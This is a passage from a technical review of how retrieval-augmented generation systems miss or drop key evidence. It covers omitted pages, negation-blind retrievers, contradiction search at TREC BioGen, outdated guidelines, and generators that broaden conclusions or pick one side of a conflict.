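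For 886 questions about multi-page documents, the top three retrieved pages included every marked page, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost 1.9 to 4.2 points. For the other 153 questions, at least one marked page was missing, and the same models lost 35 to 39 points. Each comparison uses the same questions, so the large loss can't be explained by hard-to-find answers also being hard to work out.

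Missed pages affected about 15% of the questions. A loss of 37 points on those questions lowers the average by about 5.4 points, while a loss of 3 points on the remaining 85% lowers it by about 2.6. So for these models, roughly two-thirds of the total loss came from retrieval. Sourati and colleagues did a similar breakdown for GPT-5.4 and got 63%.

What the models had learned in training helped little here. Without the document, no model scored above 21.4%, and some of that came from guessing on questions with two possible answers. Models learn a lot of medicine in training but little about a particular table in one company's annual report, which is probably why a missed page did so much more damage than a missed passage did in the medical study. A hospital's local protocols or a firm's contracts are closer to the annual report than to general medical knowledge in this respect.

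The Gemini models failed differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 even when every needed page was present. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. This is an error of commission, which a reader can catch by checking the citation. Both models date from 2025, so the contrast with Claude and GPT-6 Astra may be due more to the models' age than to which company made them.

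Retrieval was worse for long documents and for evidence spread over several pages, where omissions matter most. One retriever's top three contained 88% of the needed pages in documents of up to 20 pages, but 79% in documents of 101 to 300 pages. When the evidence was on two or more pages, the figure fell from 85% to 70%. This matters because a trial result and the warning that qualifies it are often on different pages.

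Giving the model the whole document instead of three retrieved pages raised the scores of only the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, by 2.8 to 4.3 points. Five of the nine models did worse. The three that gained still scored lower than they did with only the marked pages.

The test is easier than most RAG in one respect, since the retriever searched a single PDF known to contain the answer, while a working system also has to find the right document. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) examined 200 failures of a newer system, ThreadRAG. In 149 of them (74.5%), the initial retriever had found none of the supporting documents. In 42 (21%), the language model had the evidence and still got the answer wrong.

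### Agents that stop reading too soon

In agentic systems, some retrieval failures result from the model's own choices. Diehl and Lim (2026) studied this in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* with two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini, on multi-hop questions, which require facts from several paragraphs. A typical question asks who someone's aunt is, when one paragraph names the mother and another names the mother's sister. The agent saw the titles of 10 or 20 paragraphs and could open up to six. In a separate call, the same model then wrote the answer from what the agent had read.

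Of 6,000 answers, 2,758 did not match the reference answer. In 1,248 of these (45%), the agent failed to open at least one paragraph it needed, although all of those paragraphs were available. The agents opened only two or three paragraphs on average, well short of the limit. The proportion of mismatched answers with a needed paragraph left unopened ranged from 7.5% for Haiku on one set of questions to 67.7% for GPT-4.1 Mini on another, whose questions could require up to four paragraphs.

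To test whether skipped paragraphs caused the wrong answers, Diehl and Lim added the missing paragraphs and asked again. That fixed 26.8% of the 1,248 answers, compared with 1.4% when they asked again with the same evidence. The 335 repaired answers are 12% of all the wrong ones. Missing evidence therefore accounts for between 12% and 45% of the failures. The lower figure is probably too low, because the scoring counted correct answers as wrong if they were worded differently.

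The researchers also let the models choose up to two more paragraphs for every question, without knowing which answers were wrong. This corrected 211 wrong answers but made 83 right ones wrong. The models were poor judges of whether something was missing. They asked for more reading on nearly half of the questions, and in about half of those cases they already had everything they needed.

### Does better retrieval produce fuller answers?

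If most evidence is lost before the system starts writing, a better retriever should lead to more complete answers. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Relevance* by combining 15 retrieval set-ups with four ways of generating an answer. They used two TREC collections, one with detailed requests for reports on foreign-language news and one with short web questions. For each combination, they measured how many nuggets the retrieved documents contained and how many the answer stated with a supporting citation.

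On the news reports, a simple pipeline that searched once covered 45% of the nuggets when it used the weakest retriever and 61% when it used one of the strongest. Across the 15 set-ups, the retriever's nugget score and the answer's coverage correlated at about 0.8. Since only the retriever changed, this is fairly good evidence that better retrieval caused the fuller answers.

The link is much weaker for individual questions, where the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 depending on the pipeline and collection, so retrieval scores accounted for 7% to 31% of the variation. A team can use retrieval scores to choose a retriever, but can't tell from a good score that a particular answer is complete.

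The retrieval score that best predicted coverage gave credit for each new nugget and progressively less for repeats. An ordinary relevance score, which rewards ten documents even if they all make the same point, barely correlated with coverage on the news reports (−0.02 to 0.14). It did better on the short web questions, which a single good document can often answer.

The link also weakened when the generator ran its own searches. For a pipeline that repeatedly looked for gaps and searched again, the correlation across set-ups was only 0.29, and coverage stayed between 49% and 57% whichever retriever it used. Repeated searching partly made up for a poor retriever, but the pipeline gained little from a good one.

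For articles written from video, by contrast, better retrieval was associated with lower coverage. The articles were about major news events that the model's training data almost certainly covered. Samuel and colleagues think the model relied on memory for content and that better retrieval mainly improved accuracy. In the terms used above, $m$ was so high that $s$ hardly mattered. A test built on famous events would therefore make a retriever's omissions very hard to detect.

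Passing more passages to the generator raises $t$, but it can lower $u$. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a larger top-k put the needed evidence in the context more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) found that "deep research" agents, which search and read over many steps, did not consistently recall more of the relevant evidence than plain RAG. Their advantage came mainly from keeping irrelevant material out of the report.

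## Why do retrievers miss contrary studies, warnings and consensus statements?

Retrievers rank passages by how closely they match the question, and decisive evidence often matches poorly or no better than other passages on the subject. A warning about liver damage may not mention the benefit a patient asked about. A trial that found no benefit uses nearly the same words as the trials that found one. Better ranking would recover some of this evidence, but some of it was never in the collection.

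### How a passage gets its rank

The standard keyword method is BM25 (short for "Best Matching 25"). For every word $t$ that the query $q$ shares with passage $d$, it gives the passage some points, and then adds them up:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,d}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f_{t,d}$ is how often the word occurs in the passage, $|d|$ is the passage's length and $L$ is the average length. $\text{IDF}(t)$ is higher for rarer words, so "cirrhosis" counts for more than "patient". *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical RAG, explains that the fraction limits what a passage gains by repeating a word and corrects for the passage's length. With the common settings $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, a word that occurs once in an average-length passage contributes exactly its IDF. Two occurrences contribute 1.31 times as much, and the contribution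 always stays below 1.9 times the IDF, however often the word occurs.

Suppose someone asks, "Does the drug prevent strokes?" The sentences "The drug prevented strokes" and "The drug did not prevent strokes" get almost the same score, because the software usually reduces "prevented" to "prevent" and the query doesn't contain "not". "People with cirrhosis should avoid it" scores zero because it shares no word with the question.

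Dense search could still match that sentence, but it has to compress each passage into one vector before anyone asks anything. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, describe two common ways of doing this. Some models use the vector of a single marker token as a summary of the whole passage. Others average the vectors $t_1,\dots,t_n$ of all the tokens, in which case the match between query and passage is also an average:

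$$q\cdot p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q\cdot t_i$$

A warning that takes up a tenth of the passage then supplies only a tenth of the terms in the sum.

The usual reranker, a cross-encoder, processes the question and the passage together, so it can take account of a "not" in the passage. However, it can only reorder what the first search returned.

Developers train embedding models and cross-encoders on examples of relevance, such as passages that people marked as relevant or clicked on. MedCPT, a model for medical search, learned from 255 million clicks in the logs of PubMed, the main index of medical papers. A click shows that a title looked relevant but doesn't show whether the paper changed anyone's decision. *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs! Self-Explaining Contrastive Evidence Re-ranking* (Vargas and Pedronette, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether lemon cures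 cancer. A standard retriever may return passages that mention lemon and cancer, including misinformation, and miss the clinical evidence.

All three methods also score each passage separately, so a tenth trial that repeats the first nine can rank as high as they do. This alone can exclude a contrary study. If 20 papers score about equally and one is contrary, a random selection of five will omit it 75% of the time.

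### Contrary studies and the word "not"

A contrary study may differ from a supporting one by a single negation. The NevIR benchmark tests whether rankers notice. It contains pairs of passages that are identical except for a negation, with one question for each passage, and a ranker gets credit for a pair only if it puts the right passage first for both questions. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the original tests and added newer models:

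| Ranker | Type | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, a forerunner of BM25 | Keyword | 2.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Embedding | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Embedding | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-3B | Cross-encoder | 50.6% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| o3-mini | Language model that reorders a list | 77.3% |

Guessing would score 25%, and people score 100%. A ranker that ignores negation puts the same passage first for both questions, which scores zero, so the scores below 25% don't mean that a ranker systematically favors the wrong passage.

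Training on such pairs helped. One embedding model's score rose to about 50%, but the model then did worse at ordinary search and began returning passages about the wrong famous people. The researchers avoided much of this damage by stopping the training at a point that balanced both skills. Of the four types of ranker they trained, only the cross-encoder also improved on a different negation test.

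Reranking is probably the easiest place to fix the handling of negation, because language models have improved a great deal since o3-mini came out in early 2025. But reranking can't help with a study that the first search never returned.

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, tested first-stage retrievers on about 63,000 pairs of documents. Each pair contained a document that supported a required fact and a copy that a language model had edited to support the opposite. For example, one edit changed a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that the count often remains elevated. Each retriever scored both versions for the same query. When the edit changed less than 2% of the document, two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Jina v5, scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs, close to the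 50% expected by chance. BM25 scored the original higher in 84%.

The embedding models gave the contrary version nearly the same chance as the original. BM25 usually ranked it lower, perhaps because the edits removed words that the query contained. Abrishamchian and colleagues consider BM25's result better because it at least distinguishes the versions, but it is arguably worse for a reader who needs both sides.

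Adding the edited documents to the collection also reduced the share of required facts found in the top 20 results, by 14.5 percentage points for BM25 and about 18 for the embedding models. Some of that loss would happen with any retriever, because the number of required facts nearly doubled while the list stayed at 20 results.

Together, these tests suggest that many embedding models barely distinguish a statement from its negation, but are not strongly biased against negated statements. A retriever that ignores negation returns contrary studies roughly in proportion to their numbers, so it will usually miss them when they are rare.

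Retrievers can miss opposing arguments even when the query asks for them. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) tested instructions such as "Find statements rejecting", followed by a claim. The models frequently returned arguments on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training on this task improved them substantially.

Training can also make the problem worse. Vargas and Pedronette trained a retriever to move factual evidence closer to the query and push subjective, contradictory or irrelevant text away. That may help against misinformation, but it could also push away a sound trial that contradicts a popular claim. The method picks its negative examples by how subjective they are, so a neutrally worded trial might not be pushed away. The published results are too preliminary to tell.

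### Searching for contradictions at TREC BioGen 2025

The tests above used artificial pairs. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which systems had to find real papers that contradict a medical statement. The track also had a separate task on writing cited answers, and the sample answer for it is an example of complete treatment. It says that most studies link enlarged tonsils and adenoids to a misaligned bite, but that another study found tonsil size was not a risk factor.

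In the contradiction task, systems received 40 questions and 194 answer sentences, with some supporting papers already attached. For each sentence, they had to search 26.8 million PubMed abstracts for up to three new supporting papers and up to three contradicting ones. They had to list the contradicting papers first because those mattered more. Seven teams submitted 24 sets of results.

A language model graded all of them. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best F1 was 67.74 for supporting papers and 15.67 for contradicting papers. Experts also checked one set from each team and one from the organisers' simple baseline, reading 244 abstracts for ten of the questions. The baseline was best at finding contradictions, with a precision of 8.33 and a soft recall of 10. Soft recall gives a sentence full marks if the system found at least one paper that the experts judged to contradict it.

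These scores make the systems look somewhat worse than they are. A sentence scores zero if nobody found a paper contradicting it, even if no such paper exists. The sentences came from expert-curated answers, and some were uncontroversial, such as the statement that cannabidiol is a non-psychoactive chemical in cannabis. A perfect system would therefore have scored well below 100, though Gupta and colleagues don't report how far.

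NIST's *Proceedings* (2025) summarises several ways the teams searched for contradicting evidence. A team from Dalhousie University rewrote each statement as a supporting query and a contradicting one, then had a language model classify the results. Its contradiction F1 was at most 1.2. A Swiss team split complex claims into positive and negative parts and reached 4.21 at best. Writing an opposing query evidently isn't enough when the query's stance has little effect on what the retriever returns.

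### What a negation filter can and cannot find

A team from GE HealthCare had the second-best contradiction F1 of any team. Its paper, by Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, is useful because it compares five designs. The track had no answer key to practise on, so the team used SciFact, a set of scientific claims with abstracts labelled as supporting or contradicting them. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If $r_i$ is the position of the first correct paper for claim $i$, then

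$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A claim contributes 1 if a correct paper comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and 0 if the system doesn't find one.

| Design | MRR for support | MRR for contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 combined with dense search | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Adversarial dense search | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense search with negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
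| BM25 with negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The adversarial design generated 25 queries per claim from templates such as "fails to show", ran a dense search for each and merged the results. It scored 0.023 on the 64 contradicted claims, which is what a system would get if it ranked a correct paper first for one or two of them and found nothing for the rest. The final design, BM25 with a filter, used a separate pipeline for contradictions. This pipeline fetched 1,000 abstracts, kept only sentences that matched one of 23 negation patterns such as "no evidence of", and passed those to a model that decides whether one text contradicts another.

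The filter improved retrieval of contradictions far more than the choice between keyword and dense search did. Adding it raised BM25's score from 0.109 to 0.750 and dense search's from 0.023 to 0.766. The gap of 0.016 between the two filtered designs is about one claim out of 64. Sahoo and colleagues chose BM25 mainly for its better support score and because a dense index of all PubMed would have cost too much.

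The paper gives two explanations for the 0.023. Its summary says that negation disappears in the vectors, but its analysis attributes the result to the scoring formula. The worked example supports the analysis, because the search found a contrary abstract and the formula then gave it a low score. The claim was that the protein ALDH1 is associated with better outcomes in breast cancer, while the abstract linked it to poor prognosis. The model that checks for contradiction gave a probability of 0.99 when it compared the abstract with the claim, but 0 in the other direction. The formula averaged the two to 0.50 and then subtracted a penalty for apparent agreement, which left 0.267.

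The filter discards every contrary sentence that contains no explicit negation. "Deaths were more common in the treated group" contradicts the claim that a treatment saves lives, but contains no "not" or "no evidence of". Studies often report harms this way, so a filter designed to find failed replications could miss the more dangerous findings.

SciFact is also very easy to search. It has 5,183 abstracts, so fetching 1,000 returns almost a fifth of them. In the BioGen collection, 1,000 abstracts are about 0.004%. When experts judged the team's official results, precision for contradictions was 5% and soft recall 6.67%, below the organisers' baseline. The two tests use different measures, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the 0.750 on SciFact clearly didn't lead to good results on BioGen.

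The team ran out of time to add the contradiction pipeline to its answer-writing system, so the generator received only documents from the search for supporting evidence. According to the automatic grader, 98.77% of the generator's sentences had a supporting citation, and no citation contradicted the sentence it was attached to.

### Warnings separated from the advice they limit

A guideline might say "Adults can take 20 mg a day" at the end of one passage, and "This does not apply to people with liver disease" at the start of the next. The second passage names neither the drug nor the dose, so a search for the drug will probably rank it low. The typhoon example above has the same fault, with a passage that said "the country" without naming the Philippines, but here leaving out the passage could hurt someone. Developers can reduce the risk by adding the document's title and headings to each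 passage, or by searching short passages and then giving the generator the text around each match.

Even when the warning and the drug's name are in the same passage, its form can count against it. Fayyaz and colleagues measured this with 250 questions about facts in Wikipedia articles. For each question they wrote two versions of a document that differed in one respect, and checked which version got the higher score. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that:

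- stated the answer at the beginning and not at the end
- spelled the name exactly as the question did
- contained only the relevant sentence, without the rest of the article
- repeated the name more often

The first three effects were the strongest, and each could plausibly make a retriever miss warnings. For example, trial reports usually describe harms after benefits, and a leaflet may use a drug's generic name when the patient typed the brand name.

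The researchers then combined the effects in 250 pairs of documents. In each pair, one document repeated the name from the question and commented on it without giving the answer, while the other gave the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document said that the game had received mixed reviews, and the second named the publisher among sentences about a town in Nigeria. The retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in 0.4% to 8.0% of the pairs, depending on the retriever.

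Real passages are rarely this badly mixed, so the figures show how severe the weaknesses can be, not how often they cause errors. More realistic evidence comes from the researchers' review of 60 ordinary retrieval errors, where long documents played a part in 33. When they gave GPT-4o the document containing the answer, it was right 93.6% of the time, so the information was usable. Someone could also exploit these preferences deliberately, which is a separate problem.

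Newer and larger retrievers have the same problem. The best result, 8.0%, came from ReasonIR-8B, a 2025 model with eight billion parameters trained for questions that require reasoning. ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every token instead of compressing a passage into one, got 7.6%. Fayyaz and colleagues tested nothing later than ReasonIR, so the best embedding models of 2026 might do better on this test. However, the 2026 studies of Qwen3-Embedding found related faults in how it handles negation and familiar answers.

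### Consensus statements and their old versions

A consensus statement often covers a whole disease and gives only one or two sentences to the treatment a user asks about. An article on that treatment alone will match the question better, even if it reports a single small trial. Because retrievers favor short, narrowly focused text, they are more likely to miss the documents that weigh all the trials together.

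When a guideline changes, the old version may remain in the collection and match the question just as well as the new one. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested how well embeddings separate near-identical statements, such as three trial results for the cancer drug erlotinib that differ only in the year, trial phase and measured value. Such statements had a cosine similarity above 0.97. The documents came in groups of four, and dense search ranked the right one first 20% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The test used only 40 documents, so that difference means little, but dense search clearly did no better than guessing.

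Retrievers can also favour the old version outright. A dense retriever's embedding model is usually built from a language model that has already learned many facts. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested whether such a retriever ranks passages higher because they answer the question or because they contain the answer the model has learned. For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the well-known answer over an alternative, then compared the retrieval scores of two sentences that differed only in the answer they gave.

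In all eight retrievers, a stronger expectation went with a larger advantage for the familiar answer. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.52, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B had the highest. The pattern also appeared on questions with several correct answers and, more weakly, when the sentence with the familiar answer didn't address the question at all. If a guideline has replaced one first-choice treatment with another, this bias would favour passages that name the old treatment for as long as the model's training data favours it.

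The researchers used short template sentences and one-token answers, and included only questions for which the model predicted the well-known answer. The correlations therefore show that the bias exists, but not how often it changes the top-k results in real searches.

Filtering by date to avoid outdated documents can remove almost all the facts an answer needs. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) tested this in *NuggetIndex* on questions about facts that change over time. A filter that kept only documents dated within 180 days of the time in question raised the share of facts that were valid at that time from 84.0% to 92.1%, but it cut the share of required facts in the top 20 results from 49.7% to 0.2%. Such a filter removes old documents even if they are still correct, so it would also discard a 2018 guideline that nobody has replaced.

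The researchers' own system extracts single facts and stores each with the period for which it holds. It removes facts that newer ones have replaced and marks a fact as contested when sources disagree, so the generator can report the disagreement. Validity rose to 93.1%, and the top 20 kept 34.3% of the required facts. That is far better than the date filter but still a loss compared with 49.7%. Switching off the check on validity periods recovered most of the loss.

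If a claim from one document conflicts with a better-supported fact, the system can set the claim aside until other sources confirm it. This rule protects against invented facts, but it needs care in medicine because it can also set aside a new safety warning, which starts with only one source.

### Evidence that was never in the collection

Even a carefully built resource such as the BioGen collection can have large gaps. It stops at about the end of 2024, so a system that searches it can't find a trial or a safety alert from 2025. It also holds abstracts, not full papers. An abstract typically gives the main result, while the detailed tables of side effects are in the full text, so a search will tend to find benefits more easily than harms. Systems that can't get past a paywall have the same problem with the papers behind it.

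Unpublished trials are harder to notice, and they are disproportionately the contrary ones because researchers and sponsors are less likely to publish disappointing results. Even a retriever that returned every published paper would therefore give too favourable a picture. Trial registries are a partial remedy because they list studies when they begin. A registered trial that ended years ago without a publication is a sign that the published evidence may be incomplete, though it doesn't show whether the drug works.

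A developer can find some of these gaps without running any queries by checking whether the index contains the full, current versions of the documents that experts consider essential.

### Questions that ask for one side

The wording of a question can also exclude evidence. One BioGen question was "Why are genetically modified foods bad?" According to the background note, the patient had heard these foods were unhealthy and was worried. The patient needed to know whether the claim is true, but the question is worded as if it were, so a search for it will match passages about harm.

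Sahoo and colleagues show how four versions of their system began the answer. The earliest, built on the small model Llama-2-7B, wrote that there were "several reasons" why genetically modified food is bad. A version using GPT-4o wrote that the evidence doesn't support the claim, but cited nothing. The final version reranked passages by the patient's background note instead of the question, and gave the model an example answer to imitate. Its answer began by stating that genetically modified foods are designed to improve crop resilience, nutrition and the efficiency of food production.

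The team calls this opening neutral, and it is certainly better sourced, but it lists only advantages. A worried patient who read no further would have swapped one partial account for another. Searching with the background note is still sensible, because it contains the patient's concern. A system without such a note could reword the question neutrally, such as "What are the health effects of genetically modified foods?", and search with both versions. That would at least keep the original wording from determining which side is retrieved, although a retriever that is barely affected by negation would still return mostly whichever view is more common in the collection.

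## Why do generators leave out evidence they were given?

A generator can leave the decisive passage out of its answer even when that passage is in its context. The passage's position affects recent large models much less than it affected models in 2023. Misleading passages, disagreements between sources and the loss of qualifiers still cause omissions, although most experiments that isolate these causes used small models or models from 2025 or earlier.

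The best models of 2026 may do better. *IRB* calls leading models "highly reliable readers" because they answered accurately when the top five passages included every document they needed. But that benchmark tests whether a model can find the fact a question asks for. A model could do well on it and still omit a warning about liver damage when a patient asks only whether a drug works.

### Position in the context

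In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models were most accurate when it came first or last. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points when that document was in the middle, an effect the researchers called "lost in the middle".

*Make Position Uninformative* (2026) traces the effect of document position to training. A model learns to use position as a clue if useful documents tend to appear in certain places in the training examples, but its best strategy is to ignore the order if position carries no information.

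Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Each question came with 20 documents, and the researchers put the one with the answer in five different positions. They used 500 questions per language. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
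|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (small) | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The best of five scores will exceed the worst by chance alone, so a gap of two or three points is little cause for concern. DeepSeek's models varied even less when they reasoned at length before answering.

The other 19 documents were random, which makes them easier to dismiss than the nearly relevant ones a retriever returns. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used more realistic sets of five retrieved passages and found that relevant passages had an advantage when placed last. But *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect became marginal in practical RAG, because misleading passages can also occupy the favored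 positions.

These tests mostly check whether a model finds the facts behind one answer. Source order may matter more when the model has to combine many sources. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that order can skew which perspectives a summary covers, often in favor of the source that comes first.

### Irrelevant and misleading passages

To isolate the effect of distraction, researchers have to keep the needed passage in the context and change only what surrounds it. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) fixes the length of the context and varies the share of "hard" distractors, which are on topic but don't contain the answer. Accuracy didn't fall in proportion to that share. The title's image of ink in clear water suggests that the first few distractors do the most harm, and therefore that a filter would have to remove nearly all of them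 to help much.

The kind of distractor also matters. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, scored 73.8 on a set of multi-document questions with one kind of distractor and 29.0 with another.

Larger models differ a lot in how well they cope with extra material. In the PDF test above, the Gemini 2.5 models lost far more accuracy than newer models, even when they had every page they needed. Sourati and colleagues have good evidence that the extra pages caused this loss. It disappeared for questions about a single-page chart, where both conditions supplied the same page.

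Generators can also miss a detail that appears in only one of several similar passages. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on documents about fictional companies, so that they couldn't answer from memory. One question asked for the prices of three meeting-room services. Only one company's price table had notes that changed the fee. The model under test had every document it needed in its context, but it ignored the notes and gave the basic fee for all three services, so it got one price wrong.

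### What the model learned in training

A generator might also ignore a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, but this seems to be a limited problem, at least for leading models. *IRB* found that these models remained accurate when the retrieved evidence conflicted with their memory.

Generators, like retrievers, can mishandle negation. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) tested a model with context that included a passage edited to deny the correct answer. Accuracy was often comparatively high, reaching 54.7% on one set of questions. The researchers suggest that the model picked up the right name from the passage despite the negation. It may also have known the answer already. The denial was false, so ignoring it was correct in this test, but a generator that ignores "not" would also overlook a sound trial's finding of no benefit.

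*Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) tests a remedy. The generator first writes out relevant knowledge from its training and summarizes the retrieved passages. A second, small model then writes a report of any conflicts between the two, which is added to the generator's context before it answers. With a small Llama model, accuracy on one question set rose from 40.3% with ordinary RAG to 63.9%. Accuracy was 60.3% without the conflict report, so most of the gain came from the other steps. Across two models and three question sets, the report added 0.6 to 3.7 points.

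The test scored whether answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether the system would tell a reader about both sides. The answer keys were also partly out of date. The researchers examined 1,000 questions from one popular set and corrected the answers to 240, mostly because the facts had changed. With an uncorrected key, a model could lose marks for using a new document instead of its memory.

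### Length limits and lost qualifiers

A word limit forces a generator to omit facts. At 20 words per fact, a 400-word answer at TREC could hold about 20 facts, drawn from 100 passages. But the limit doesn't determine which facts the generator omits. A good experiment would give one generator the same passages under several word limits and record which required facts it dropped first.

The available evidence is indirect. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compares transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with shortened versions. Shortening tended to remove conversational expressions of doubt, and formal ones increased too little to make up for the loss. Such expressions are easy to cut because the text seems to mean the same without them.

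Qualifiers can disappear even without a strict length limit. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on whom it applies to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

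One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" in controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary left out the two weekly doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, all of which were in the abstract, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

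Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had at least one broad conclusion of this kind. The models' summaries of the same abstracts had many more:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | With an instruction to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The instruction to avoid inaccuracies worsened the results for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee offer only a speculative explanation, comparing the effect to what happens when people are told not to think of something. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

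People exaggerate findings too, but specialists did so less than models in a study of summaries of 100 medical articles. The specialists had written their summaries for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

These figures overstate the number of errors of omission. A summary counted as broader if it changed "coffee did not increase" extra heartbeats to "does not increase", and few readers would act differently because of the tense. The dulaglutide summary is more serious, since someone might take the drug expecting to lose weight.

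Newer models have the same tendency. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite single sentences from research papers and X-ray reports. A separate model judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. One report listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the rewrite stated it as the cause.

Certainty changed in 12.5% to 75.3% of the outputs, depending on the model and task. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The rates were highest for rewriting research findings as news and lowest for simplifying X-ray reports for patients. These rates are approximate because people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, but the judge agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did.

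When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased medical text, it had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced these changes but didn't eliminate them. Repeated rewriting is a particular risk for research agents that summarize their own summaries.

Training may encourage generators to leave out evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training favor confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated unqualified scientific statements more highly than laypeople or experts did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science.

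### Choosing one side of a conflict

When sources disagree, a generator can follow one of them without mentioning the disagreement. Sometimes this is built into the system. *ConflictRAG* (2026) includes a comparison system that writes its answer from only the highest-ranked passage, so the generator never receives conflicting passages.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a test called RAMDocs in which a system should report some disagreements between documents but not others. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth has two valid answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. Another document falsely gives the basketball player's year of birth as 1998. A good system reports the first two answers and ignores the third.

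The set has 500 questions, each with one to three valid answers, and one to three documents support each valid answer. For each question, the researchers added up to two documents with a false answer substituted for the true one, and up to two that were irrelevant or low-quality. Each question came with 5.5 documents on average, 3.8 of which supported a valid answer. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one.

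Wang and colleagues also proposed a method, MADAM-RAG, in which copies of a model debate. Each copy receives one document and answers from that alone. Another step, the aggregator, combines the answers and explains its reasoning, and the copies can then revise their answers. This continues for up to three rounds. The table compares ordinary RAG, in which one model receives all the documents together, with the debate method. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

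| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigDocs (several valid answers) | 54.2 → 58.2 | 41.2 → 52.7 | 51.5 → 63.0 |
| FaithEval (misinformation) | 27.3 → 43.1 | 38.5 → 57.7 | 21.0 → 38.5 |
| RAMDocs (both, plus noise) | 32.6 → 34.4 | 20.6 → 26.4 | 25.0 → 28.0 |

Debate helped most when the task was only to reject misinformation. On RAMDocs, where the system also had to keep every valid answer, debate raised scores by only 1.8 to 5.8 points. With 5.5 documents and three rounds, it can also take about 20 model calls instead of one. All three models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

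A smaller experiment from the same work tested how unequal support affects answers when all misinformation and noise are removed. The researchers used 200 questions with two valid answers, one supported by a single document and the other by one, two or three. As the imbalance grew, the accuracy of ordinary RAG fell by up to 8%, which the researchers attribute to the model dropping the answer with less support. The debate method reduced this loss because each document had its own copy of the model.

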